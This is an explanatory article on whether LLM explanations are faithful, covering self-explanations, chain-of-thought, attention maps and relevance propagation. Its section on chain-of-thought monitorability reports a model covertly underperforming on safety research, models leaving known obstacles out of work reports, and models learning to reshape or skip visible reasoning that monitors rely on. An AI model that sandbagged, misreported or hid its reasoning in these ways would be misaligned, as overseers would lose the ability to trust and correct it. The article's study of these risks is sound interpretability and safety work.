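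Asking for explanations also changed the answers. ChatGPT classified 92 per cent of the reviews correctly when it only had to classify them, 88 per cent when it had to score the words afterwards and 85 per cent when it scored them first. With the short lists, accuracy was 83 per cent when the list came after the classification and 80 per cent when it came before. Each percentage point is one review, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Still, accuracy was lower in all four cases, including the two in which ChatGPT classified the review before explaining anything. The request can change the answer even then because it is part of the prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the same model with two different prompts as two different models. A user who adds "and explain why" may get an explanation of a different answer from the one ChatGPT would otherwise have given.

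### When people approve the explanation

Reviewers who judge self-explanations by reading them tend to be more impressed. For *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, medical experts read GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanations for 200 texts from each of six datasets. They approved 88 to 95 per cent of the explanations for individual facts that ChatGPT had extracted correctly, and 76 to 81 per cent of those that covered a whole text. (The article itself says "over 750%" for most datasets, which must be a misprint.)

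On a dataset that required ChatGPT to find pairs of medical terms and the relation between them, it scored 9.9 out of 100, against 60.1 for the best specialised system. The scoring counted near misses as errors. Despite the low score, the experts approved 79 per cent of ChatGPT's whole-text explanations on that dataset, so their approval can't have depended much on whether its answers were right.

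ChatGPT's stated confidence was no better a guide. Its dataset averages ranged from 79.3 to 82.2 for correct facts and from 78.9 to 81.9 for incorrect ones, and on one dataset it was slightly more confident when it was wrong. The researchers also report that 91 to 96 per cent of the explanations were "faithful", meaning that they stuck to the medical text, not that they matched the model's computation. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* (2023), an earlier assessment on 14 datasets, also found that ChatGPT gave high-quality explanations but was overconfident.

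### Are self-explanations explanations at all?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that when someone asks a model to explain an answer, the text it generates doesn't accurately reflect the mechanical process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside that process, and warns that mistaking them for the model's reasoning can do serious harm. They may still be useful for prompting people to think critically about an answer.

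The best reply is that the origin of a statement doesn't settle whether it is accurate. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and the explanation could draw on some of the same internal information. An explanation can also be informative without describing every step. If ChatGPT's explanation for rating "Never dull" as positive cites the word "Never", it implies that removing the word would change the rating, which anyone can check. On this view, experiments are needed to determine whether models can report on their own processing.

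So far, the experiments mostly support Sarkar's caution. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to change an input so that they would have given a different answer. Changing "Never dull" to "Often dull" shows what the verdict depended on because the change is small, while replacing it with "A tedious waste of two hours" also reverses the verdict but reveals almost nothing. The models usually managed to reverse their answers, but with much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they tended to change too little, and the answer stayed the same. Their written reasoning showed no attempt to predict how they would respond to the altered input, and prompting them to do so hardly helped. One likely reason is that training teaches models to predict the outside world but gives them little reason to learn about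 their own decisions.

*Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights on three classification tasks. It found that the models' explanations of their own answers largely agreed with human judgement, but that the reasoning they suggested differed from the models' actual reasoning. Newer models do not necessarily give fuller accounts. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

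Because models fail these tests so often, a user has no good reason to believe a particular self-explanation until someone has checked it by perturbation. Sarkar's title is still too sweeping if it means that a self-explanation can never match the model's computation.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is a better candidate for an explanation than a statement made afterwards, because it can influence the answer. If a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 340 + 68, its answer of 408 can depend on those two numbers.

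However, the model may have computed 408 in its layers and written the sum only because worked solutions usually contain one. A researcher could test this by changing 68 to 78 in the written sum and letting the model continue. An answer of 418 would show that the model was using the written numbers, while 408 would suggest that it got the answer another way. People outside OpenAI can't run this test on ChatGPT's hidden reasoning.

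Most of the recent research is on the narrower question of whether a model's reasoning helps an observer notice misbehaviour, which researchers call monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes reading a model's reasoning as a promising safety measure, though imperfect and possibly fragile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. The reasoning can be useful in this way without being a complete account of the computation.

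ChatGPT's written reasoning has become less useful for explaining its answers with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI made available to paying ChatGPT users, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI tested whether models could alter their written reasoning when told to. It had found earlier models surprisingly bad at this, which it considered good news because it suggested that they couldn't easily disguise their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the newer results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens: GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. If a model can leave a subject out of its reasoning and still reach the same answer, the reasoning doesn't reliably show what the answer depended on.

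Astra's reasoning can also omit an influence when nobody has told the model to leave it out. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research, for example by abandoning solutions that worked. They gave it matched coding tasks that the prompt described as either safety research or capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capabilities description. In most of the sessions where the researchers had first noticed the problem, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. This perturbation therefore exposed an influence that a reader of the reasoning would probably have missed, though it didn't reveal the cause. Marcus Williams, whom the article also quotes, saw no evidence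 of strategy and thought that the model might find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly.

Sometimes there is no written reasoning to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, it measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

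OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from the previous month, helps explain the increase. It found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer. This kind of network passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes a token.

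OpenAI expects its models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, though it calls its measurements imperfect proxies. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. But a chain of thought can be uninformative even when the model isn't evading a monitor. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing anything down can certainly judge a two-word film review that way, which would leave no reasoning to examine.

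## Can attention weights show why ChatGPT gave an answer?

A model that rates "Never dull" without writing down any reasoning still computes attention weights for the two words. Unlike a self-explanation, these weights are part of the computation behind the answer. They are easy to draw as a heatmap, which colours words with larger weights more strongly. Fraiwan and Khasawneh, and later Haque and Li, proposed using these heatmaps to explain ChatGPT. But a heatmap can show one step in the model accurately and still explain the answer badly, because it leaves out what information an attention head passes on and what the rest of the network does with it.

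### How a head computes its output

An attention head starts by turning the vector at each position into three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It does this by multiplying the vector by three matrices of model weights. Loosely speaking, the query represents the kind of information a position needs, the key represents the kind of information a position has, and the value is the information that the head passes on. These roles are a description of what the matrices do after training. The whole calculation is

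softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables that list the queries, keys and values with one row per position, and *d* is the number of entries in each query. It has four steps:

1. The head multiplies each query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is a score, which is high when the query and the key match.
2. It divides every score by √*d*, because longer vectors would otherwise give larger scores.
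3. The softmax function turns each position's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. GPT models leave out later positions at this step.
4. Each position receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by its attention weights.

Suppose a position can draw on two tokens, and the score for the first is higher by 1.39. Since *e* to the power of 1.39 is about 4, the first token gets four times the weight of the second, or 0.8 against 0.2. On a heatmap it would look much more important. But suppose the values, simplified to single numbers, are 1 for the first token and 5 for the second:

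output = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8

The second token contributes more than the first, despite having a quarter of its weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction for this. Real values are vectors, so they multiply each value vector by its attention weight and measure the length of the result:

contribution of a token = ‖*α* *f*(*x*)‖

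Here *α* is the attention weight, *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector after the head converts it back to the same number of dimensions as the layer's main vectors, and the double bars stand for a vector's length.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with the lengths of value vectors in BERT, a 2018 language model in which every position can draw on the whole text. Earlier researchers had found that many of BERT's attention heads gave very large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vectors were short wherever its attention weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The short vectors nearly offset the large weights, so the separator contributed little. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare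 ones, but not smaller attention weights, so a map of the weights alone would overstate the contribution of words like "the".

For ordinary words, the correction is usually small. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 per cent around the average, which is too little to reverse the ranking of two words with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

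The researchers also tested the correction on a system that translates German into English. They used attention to guess which German word each English word came from, and compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with plain weights and 25.0 per cent with value-weighted attention. Two programs built for aligning words had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. The correction brought the guesses closer to human judgements about translation, but this is weaker evidence that the corrected scores are faithful to what the model computed.

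### Combining thousands of heads

OpenAI has not published the number of attention heads in ChatGPT's recent models, but it has for its two open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each. It therefore computes 2,304 sets of attention weights for every token it writes, and an analyst has to decide which to look at or how to combine them.

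One option is to study a single head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its attention there. Otherwise it attends to a marker that the software places at the start of every text. This head's map is informative because the pattern is simple and an analyst can check it on as many texts as necessary. Using a single head to explain a single answer is riskier, because someone who expects "Ice" to have mattered will probably find a map that highlights it among the 2,304 available.

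Averaging all the heads in a layer avoids this temptation but loses information. If one head attends only to "Ice" and another only to "bears", the average weight on each word is 0.5, the same as if both heads had divided their attention equally. The average also counts every head equally, even if some add almost nothing to the running total and others add a lot.

There is a further problem in the later layers. By then, the vector at "bears" has taken in information from "Ice", so a head that attends to "bears" may be collecting information about ice. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the original words. They average the heads in each layer to get one table of attention weights, *A*, and then calculate

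0.5*A* + 0.5*I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the part of each vector that the layer carries over unchanged. Multiplying the adjusted tables of all the layers gives the rollout.

Take a text of two tokens and a model of two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. In both layers, the second token gives 0.4 of its attention to the first token and 0.6 to itself. The calculation goes as follows:

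| | Share from first token | Share from second token |
|---|---|---|
| Second token's attention in each layer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After mixing with the identity matrix | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.36 | 0.64 |

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* describes the same multiplication as a sum over paths, which makes the last row easier to follow. Information can move from the first token to the second in the first layer and then stay there, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It can also stay at the first token in the first layer and move to the second token in the second layer, which gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, for a total of 0.36. The only path from the second token to itself gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

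Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared the attention scores with a perturbation test that blanked out one word at a time, much like leave-one-out. At the last layer, the average rank correlation with this test was 0.29 for plain attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Plain weights from the first layer reached 0.69, presumably because each vector there still mostly represents its own word. Neither method worked well on a larger model trained to classify film reviews. There, the correlations with gradient scores, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input, were 0.09 for plain attention and 0.13 for rollout.

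These were also models in which every position could draw on the whole text. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the one-way attention of GPT models would bias rollout towards the beginning of the text. In the two-token example, the second token keeps 80 per cent of its own share in each layer, so after 12 layers it has 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, and the first token has 93 per cent. After 36 layers, the first token has more than 99.9 per cent, even though the second gives most of its attention to itself in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting for the number of positions that each token can see, but they did not test this.

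Rollout makes other doubtful assumptions. It gives the attention update and the carried-over vector equal shares, regardless of their sizes. As Suzuki, Hino and Murata point out in *LIG* (2026), it also ignores the feed-forward blocks and the size of the value vectors. It doesn't depend on the output being explained either, so the rollout is the same for "Arctic" as for "wild". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this last problem by combining attention with gradients and with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which start from a particular output.

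### Why the first word lights up

In most large language models, a heatmap of the attention weights shows one token standing out for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. This token, called an attention sink, is usually the first in the text. Barbero and colleagues measured sinks in three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open-weight models, using 170 prompts. The first token received at least 80 per cent of a head's attention, on average, in 46 per cent of the heads in the smallest model, 73 per cent in the middle one and 78 per cent in the largest, which has 16,128 heads.

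Sinks arise partly because the softmax function forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its attention somewhere. If it attends to a token with a very short value vector, its output is close to zero and the running total barely changes. The first token suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it. The first token itself can't attend to any other token, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, attention never mixes information from the rest of the text into it. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, for example, the value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the marker at the start of the text.

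Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the layers blend the vectors of different words. When they changed one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the network if they had removed the opening marker. In small models they trained with this marker always first, removing it eliminated the sink and made the predictions far worse. A model can thus depend heavily on a token that means nothing to the reader.

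Developers can leave the marker out of a heatmap, but some models do not use a marker. In those models the sink forms at the first token, according to the same experiments. This could easily mislead someone studying "Ice bears live in the". "Ice" would be the first token and would light up in many heads, so it could look as if the model had noticed the decisive word. A simple check is to put another sentence in front of the prompt. If the colour moves to the first word of that sentence, it was due to the position of "Ice" and not its meaning.

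Deleting the first token from the picture and rescaling the remaining weights creates a different distortion. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, 0.04 to "bears" and 0.01 to the other words. After rescaling, "bears" has 0.8 of the attention, so the head appears to have concentrated on it, even though the head may have contributed almost nothing.

Some sinks carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds that look alike on an attention map. In one, the sink has a very short value vector and the head does almost nothing. In the other, the value vector has a normal length and the head sends the same information to many positions. The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the sinks' values and measuring the effect on the model's later vectors. They tested image models, where each position can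 draw on all the others, so the proportions may differ in language models. But the ambiguity follows from the attention formula, which multiplies the weights by values that the map doesn't show.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss so that a head can also attend to nothing. Each head has a learned number *b* that takes part in the softmax function as if it were the score of an additional token:

attention weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*b*) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …]

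where *s*ⱼ is the token's score and exp means *e* to the power of what is in the brackets. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious instructions hidden in their input, explains that the model then discards the share belonging to *b* without rescaling the rest. In the earlier example, the two tokens had weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If exp(*b*) is as large as the other terms combined, their weights become 0.4 and 0.1, and the head's output is half as large. A heatmap that adjusts its colours to the largest weight would look the same in both cases.

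Even with this design, the smaller gpt-oss model still has sinks at the first token, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). Their strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because every other layer can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. Once a text is longer than that, the first token is out of reach in those layers. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) notes that an attention weight of zero then reflects the design and doesn't show whether the token still functions as a sink elsewhere. An average over all the layers would therefore mix zeros imposed by the window with low weights on tokens that were within reach.

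### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating attention maps well before ChatGPT existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on recurrent networks that processed a text one word at a time, in both directions. A single attention layer then weighted the resulting vectors, and an output layer made the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles, and tweets about drug side effects, finding diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions about a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

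The attention weights agreed only weakly with the other measures. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average for each dataset and class was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradient scores, and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out. The gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the recurrent network had mixed information from different words before the attention layer received it, so a large weight on the position of "waste" was not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

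Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and in many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also used optimisation to look for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They found such weights for a large share of the texts. The model scored one film review 0.01, or almost certainly negative, and the score stayed the same when the weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste". The main exception was the diabetes dataset, where changing the attention did change the prediction for records that showed the disease, probably because a few words were enough to identify it.

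Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model's attention component learns to work together with its other components, but Jain and Wallace had inserted weights that no trained model had produced. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust, so finding a new set that leaves a single score unchanged is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation of a prediction even if other explanations exist.

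They proposed four tests of their own, which they ran on the same kind of recurrent network:

1. They forced the model to give every word the same weight. On two datasets of news texts, it performed almost as well as before, so attention was hardly doing anything there that could explain a prediction. They dropped these datasets.
2. They trained the model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much its attention varied by chance. For short film reviews it varied little. For hospital records without diabetes it varied a lot, which made the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found for them less remarkable.
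3. They gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler classifier that looked at each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped.
4. They trained a complete second model, an adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible.

The following table shows the F1 scores for the four remaining datasets. An F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when the classifier misses positive cases or raises false alarms.

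| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, recurrent model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

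The original attention weights helped the simple model on every dataset, most on diabetes. The adversary's weights were much worse except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. However, on all four datasets, the adversary, a complete model, could match the original's performance with substantially different attention, although its weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

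The reply is a strong objection to the search for extreme weights but a weaker one to the shuffling. If the score stays near 0.01 however the weights are shuffled, the prediction did not depend on which words had the large weights, whether or not a trained model would have produced the shuffled version. In the third test, weights that help a different model must contain information about the task, for instance that "waste" is a useful word for recognising bad reviews, but they may not show what the first model relied on for a particular review. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged much of this, writing that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction cautious.

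### Tests on models that write text

The models in this dispute were small classifiers with a single attention layer. A GPT model has many layers, so information from different words has more opportunity to mix. This is a reason to expect attention to be less faithful in GPT models, but the 2019 results can't establish that.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared several attribution methods on two open-weight chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models classified film reviews, answered yes-or-no questions, explained events in a story and wrote biographies. One method used the plain attention weights of the last layer as attributions. Huang and Chan randomly erased parts of the input, using each method's scores to set the chance of erasing a token, and measured how much the model's predictions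 changed. As in the 2023 test of ChatGPT's self-explanations, they checked whether a prediction survived when they mostly kept the tokens with high scores (sufficiency) and changed when they mostly erased them (comprehensiveness). Higher results are better on both tests.

They made sure that every method erased the same expected amount. In an older version of the test on film reviews, random scores had beaten attention on sufficiency only because they kept about 80 words of each review, while attention kept about 17.

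With the fairer version, attention had an average sufficiency score of 0.493 on one model, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.461 on the other, compared with 0.365. Its comprehensiveness scores were close to those of random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 on the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the second. Keeping the tokens with high attention weights therefore preserved predictions somewhat better than keeping random tokens, but erasing them did no more damage than erasing random tokens, possibly because the model could find the same information elsewhere in the text. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention scores with value vectors and gradients, did best on comprehensiveness. It scored 0.919 on the first model but only 0.520 on the second, so no method showed a large advantage there. The test did not include rollout or the value-weighted correction by Kobayashi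 and colleagues.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help generative models keep track of earlier text. They changed the models' attention directly while the models ran, adding a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head just before the softmax step. The largest constant raised the average attention these tokens received by 16 to 24 per cent.

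If attention measured how much the tokens contributed, increasing it should have changed how well the models used earlier text. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion weights showed no significant improvement. An OPT model of similar size did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over longer ones, and the effects roughly cancelled out. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse, but the researchers tested it with only two random seeds. They also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places apart, so it may not have occurred over longer distances.

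Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did improve some predictions, and it harmed predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a comma helps because the model computes a new vector there, containing information about the preceding clause. Increasing the attention to an existing comma adds no such information. This explanation is reasonable, but the random words were also inserted in random places, which may account for part of the difference.

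Another of their arguments does not hold up. They say that the rate at which attention declines with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, and cite a comparison between OPT and the smaller Llama model. But attention declined more slowly in OPT, and OPT was also better at retrieving distant facts, as someone who trusted attention would have predicted. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT got 84 per cent correct, against 58.5 per cent for the Llama model.

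Like Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment, both papers nevertheless suggest that the output can change surprisingly little when attention shifts heavily to different tokens or when highly attended tokens are removed from the text. Neither shows that attention never matters. Dangal and Shakya changed all the heads at once in models with at most 3.2 billion weights, so their results provide little evidence about whether a particular head is essential to a particular answer.

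### Where information comes from, and why a token wins

An attention map is good for showing where a head takes its information from. In OpenAI's experiment with Python code, for example, a head's attention to the opening quotation mark showed how information about the type of mark reached the end of the text. The researchers had to find out separately what the head copied.

A map cannot answer the question of why the model chose one token over another, because the model computes its attention weights before it scores the candidates. The weights at "the" are the same whether the analyst asks about "Arctic", "wild" or "Antarctic". What differs is how the information that the head has collected affects each candidate's logit. For a head in the last layer, leaving aside normalisation and the final feed-forward block, a token's contribution to the gap between two logits is

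*α* × (*f*(*x*) · *u*)

where *α* and *f*(*x*) are the attention weight and converted value vector as before, and *u* is the direction in which a vector has to move to raise the first candidate above the second. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The value-weighted correction includes the length of *f*(*x*) but not its direction, so it can't tell whether a token helped "Arctic" or hurt it.

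Suppose that such a head gives "bears" a weight of 0.6 and "Ice" a weight of 0.3. The effects of their values on the two gaps might be as follows:

| Gap to explain | Contribution of "bears" | Contribution of "Ice" |
|---|---|---|
| "Arctic" over "wild" | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| "Arctic" over "Antarctic" | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |

"Ice" is the main reason the model chose "Arctic" over "wild", since bears in general live in the wild. It doesn't explain why the model chose "Arctic" over "Antarctic", since the Antarctic has plenty of ice but no bears. The heatmap is identical for both comparisons and makes "bears" look twice as important as "Ice".

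Even this calculation covers only one head in the last layer. Heads in earlier layers affect the logits through all the later computation, and the attention weights depend on queries and keys that earlier layers helped to produce. To find out why "Arctic" scored highest, an analyst would have to work backwards from its score through all of these steps.

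## How does layer-wise relevance propagation trace an answer back to the prompt?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output to the prompt. An analyst divides the logit of the chosen token among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units of the layer before. This continues until every token of the prompt has its own relevance.

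Bach, Binder and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It gives each pixel a relevance score. Pixels with positive relevance are evidence for a label such as "cat", and those with negative relevance are evidence against it. A language model has tokens instead of pixels, but the relevance in every layer still adds up to the same total. If "Arctic" has a logit of 6, the relevance of the five words in "Ice bears live in the" should add up to 6.

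### Dividing a score in a small network

Many ways of dividing a score keep the total constant, so an analyst also needs a rule for who gets what. The usual choice for language models is the ε-rule, which divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each earlier unit contributed to its value:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε sign(*z*ⱼ)) ] *R*ⱼ

Here *i* is a unit in the earlier layer and *j* is a unit in the later one. *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are their relevance, *x*ᵢ is the value of unit *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the model weight that connects the two units. The product *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ is what *i* contributed to *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of all contributions to *j*, plus a constant called a bias if the unit has one. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero, and sign(*z*ⱼ) is 1 or −1, so that ε always moves the denominator away from zero. The sum over *j* gives the total relevance that unit *i*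 receives from the later layer.

Take a network with two inputs, A and B, whose values are 2 and 1. It has two hidden units, H1 and H2, and no biases:

H1 = (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 1

H2 = (0.5 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 3

output = H1 + H2 = 4

Leaving out ε, the backward calculation is as follows:

1. The output starts with a relevance of 4. H1 contributed 1 to it and H2 contributed 3, so they receive 1 and 3.
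2. H1 has a relevance of 1 to divide. A contributed 2 to its value and B contributed −1, so A receives (2/1) × 1 = 2 and B receives (−1/1) × 1 = −1.
3. H2 has a relevance of 3 to divide. A contributed 1 to its value and B contributed 2, so A receives (1/3) × 3 = 1 and B receives (2/3) × 3 = 2.

| | Through H1 | Through H2 | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 3 | 4 |

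B supports the output through H2 but counts against it through H1. Its final score of 1 is the sum of these opposing contributions, so a heatmap of the inputs would show B as mildly helpful and hide the negative contribution.

Bach and colleagues warn that a rule can keep the total constant and still mislead. For example, an analyst could split H1's relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. A would then receive 2/3 and B 1/3, which still adds up to 1, but B would seem to have raised H1 when it actually lowered H1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns that some rules can also assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. This can happen if a rule counts only positive contributions and an input raises one hidden unit by exactly as much as it lowers another.

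The ε-rule takes the signs of contributions into account, but it needs ε because contributions can nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, giving it a value of 0.01, and the next layer multiplies that value by 100. The unit then has a relevance of 1, and without ε its inputs would receive 500 and −499. Setting ε to 0.1 reduces these to about 45.5 and −45.4, which add up to only 0.09, so ε has absorbed most of the relevance. Analysts normally choose a much smaller ε to avoid losing this much.

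Biases absorb relevance too. If H2 had a bias of 1, its value would be 4 and the output would be 5. A and B would still receive 3 and 1, and the bias would receive the remaining 1. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest testing LRP software by setting all the biases to zero and checking that the tokens' relevance adds up to the logit.

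Most networks also apply an activation function to each hidden value. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero. An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes all of the output's relevance to the input. H1 and H2 are both positive, so adding ReLU to the example changes neither the output nor the relevance.

But ReLU does change what happens if someone removes A. H1 would fall to −1, which ReLU would replace with 0, and H2 would fall to 2. The output would drop by 2, from 4 to 2, although A has a relevance of 3. Without ReLU, the output would drop by exactly 3. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that relevance matches the effect of removing an input (leave-one-out) in a purely linear network. Language models are not linear, so a token's relevance, which is its share of the score that the model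 gave, need not predict what the model would do without that token.

### Normalisation layers

The ε-rule can handle much of a transformer. For example, a layer adds its updates to the running total, so if an entry of the vector was 3 and the attention block added 1, the rule splits the relevance between the old value and the update in the ratio of 3 to 1. But the rule assumes that the model multiplies values by fixed weights, whereas in normalisation layers and attention heads, the model multiplies numbers that both depend on the prompt.

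A normalisation layer rescales a vector by dividing its entries by a measure of their overall size. Doubling every entry doubles this measure, so the result stays the same. A method that takes both changes into account will therefore conclude that the entries, taken together, contributed almost nothing. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how much relevance would get through a common type of normalisation layer if an analyst used plain gradients:

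share that gets through = δ / (*v* + δ)

where *v* is the variance of the entries and δ is a small constant that the layer adds to avoid dividing by zero. If *v* is 1 and δ is 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

LRP can prevent relevance from vanishing during normalisation by holding the scaling factor constant. For a vector with the entries 3 and 4, one kind of normalisation multiplies both by about 0.28. LRP treats 0.28 as if it were a fixed model weight, so each entry keeps the relevance of its rescaled version. *AttnLRP* derives the same rule in a different way. However, the rule ignores how a large entry shrinks all the others by increasing the vector's overall size.

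### Two ways through an attention head

In the earlier example of an attention head, two tokens had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 1 and 5, so the output was 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Suppose the output's relevance is also 1.8.

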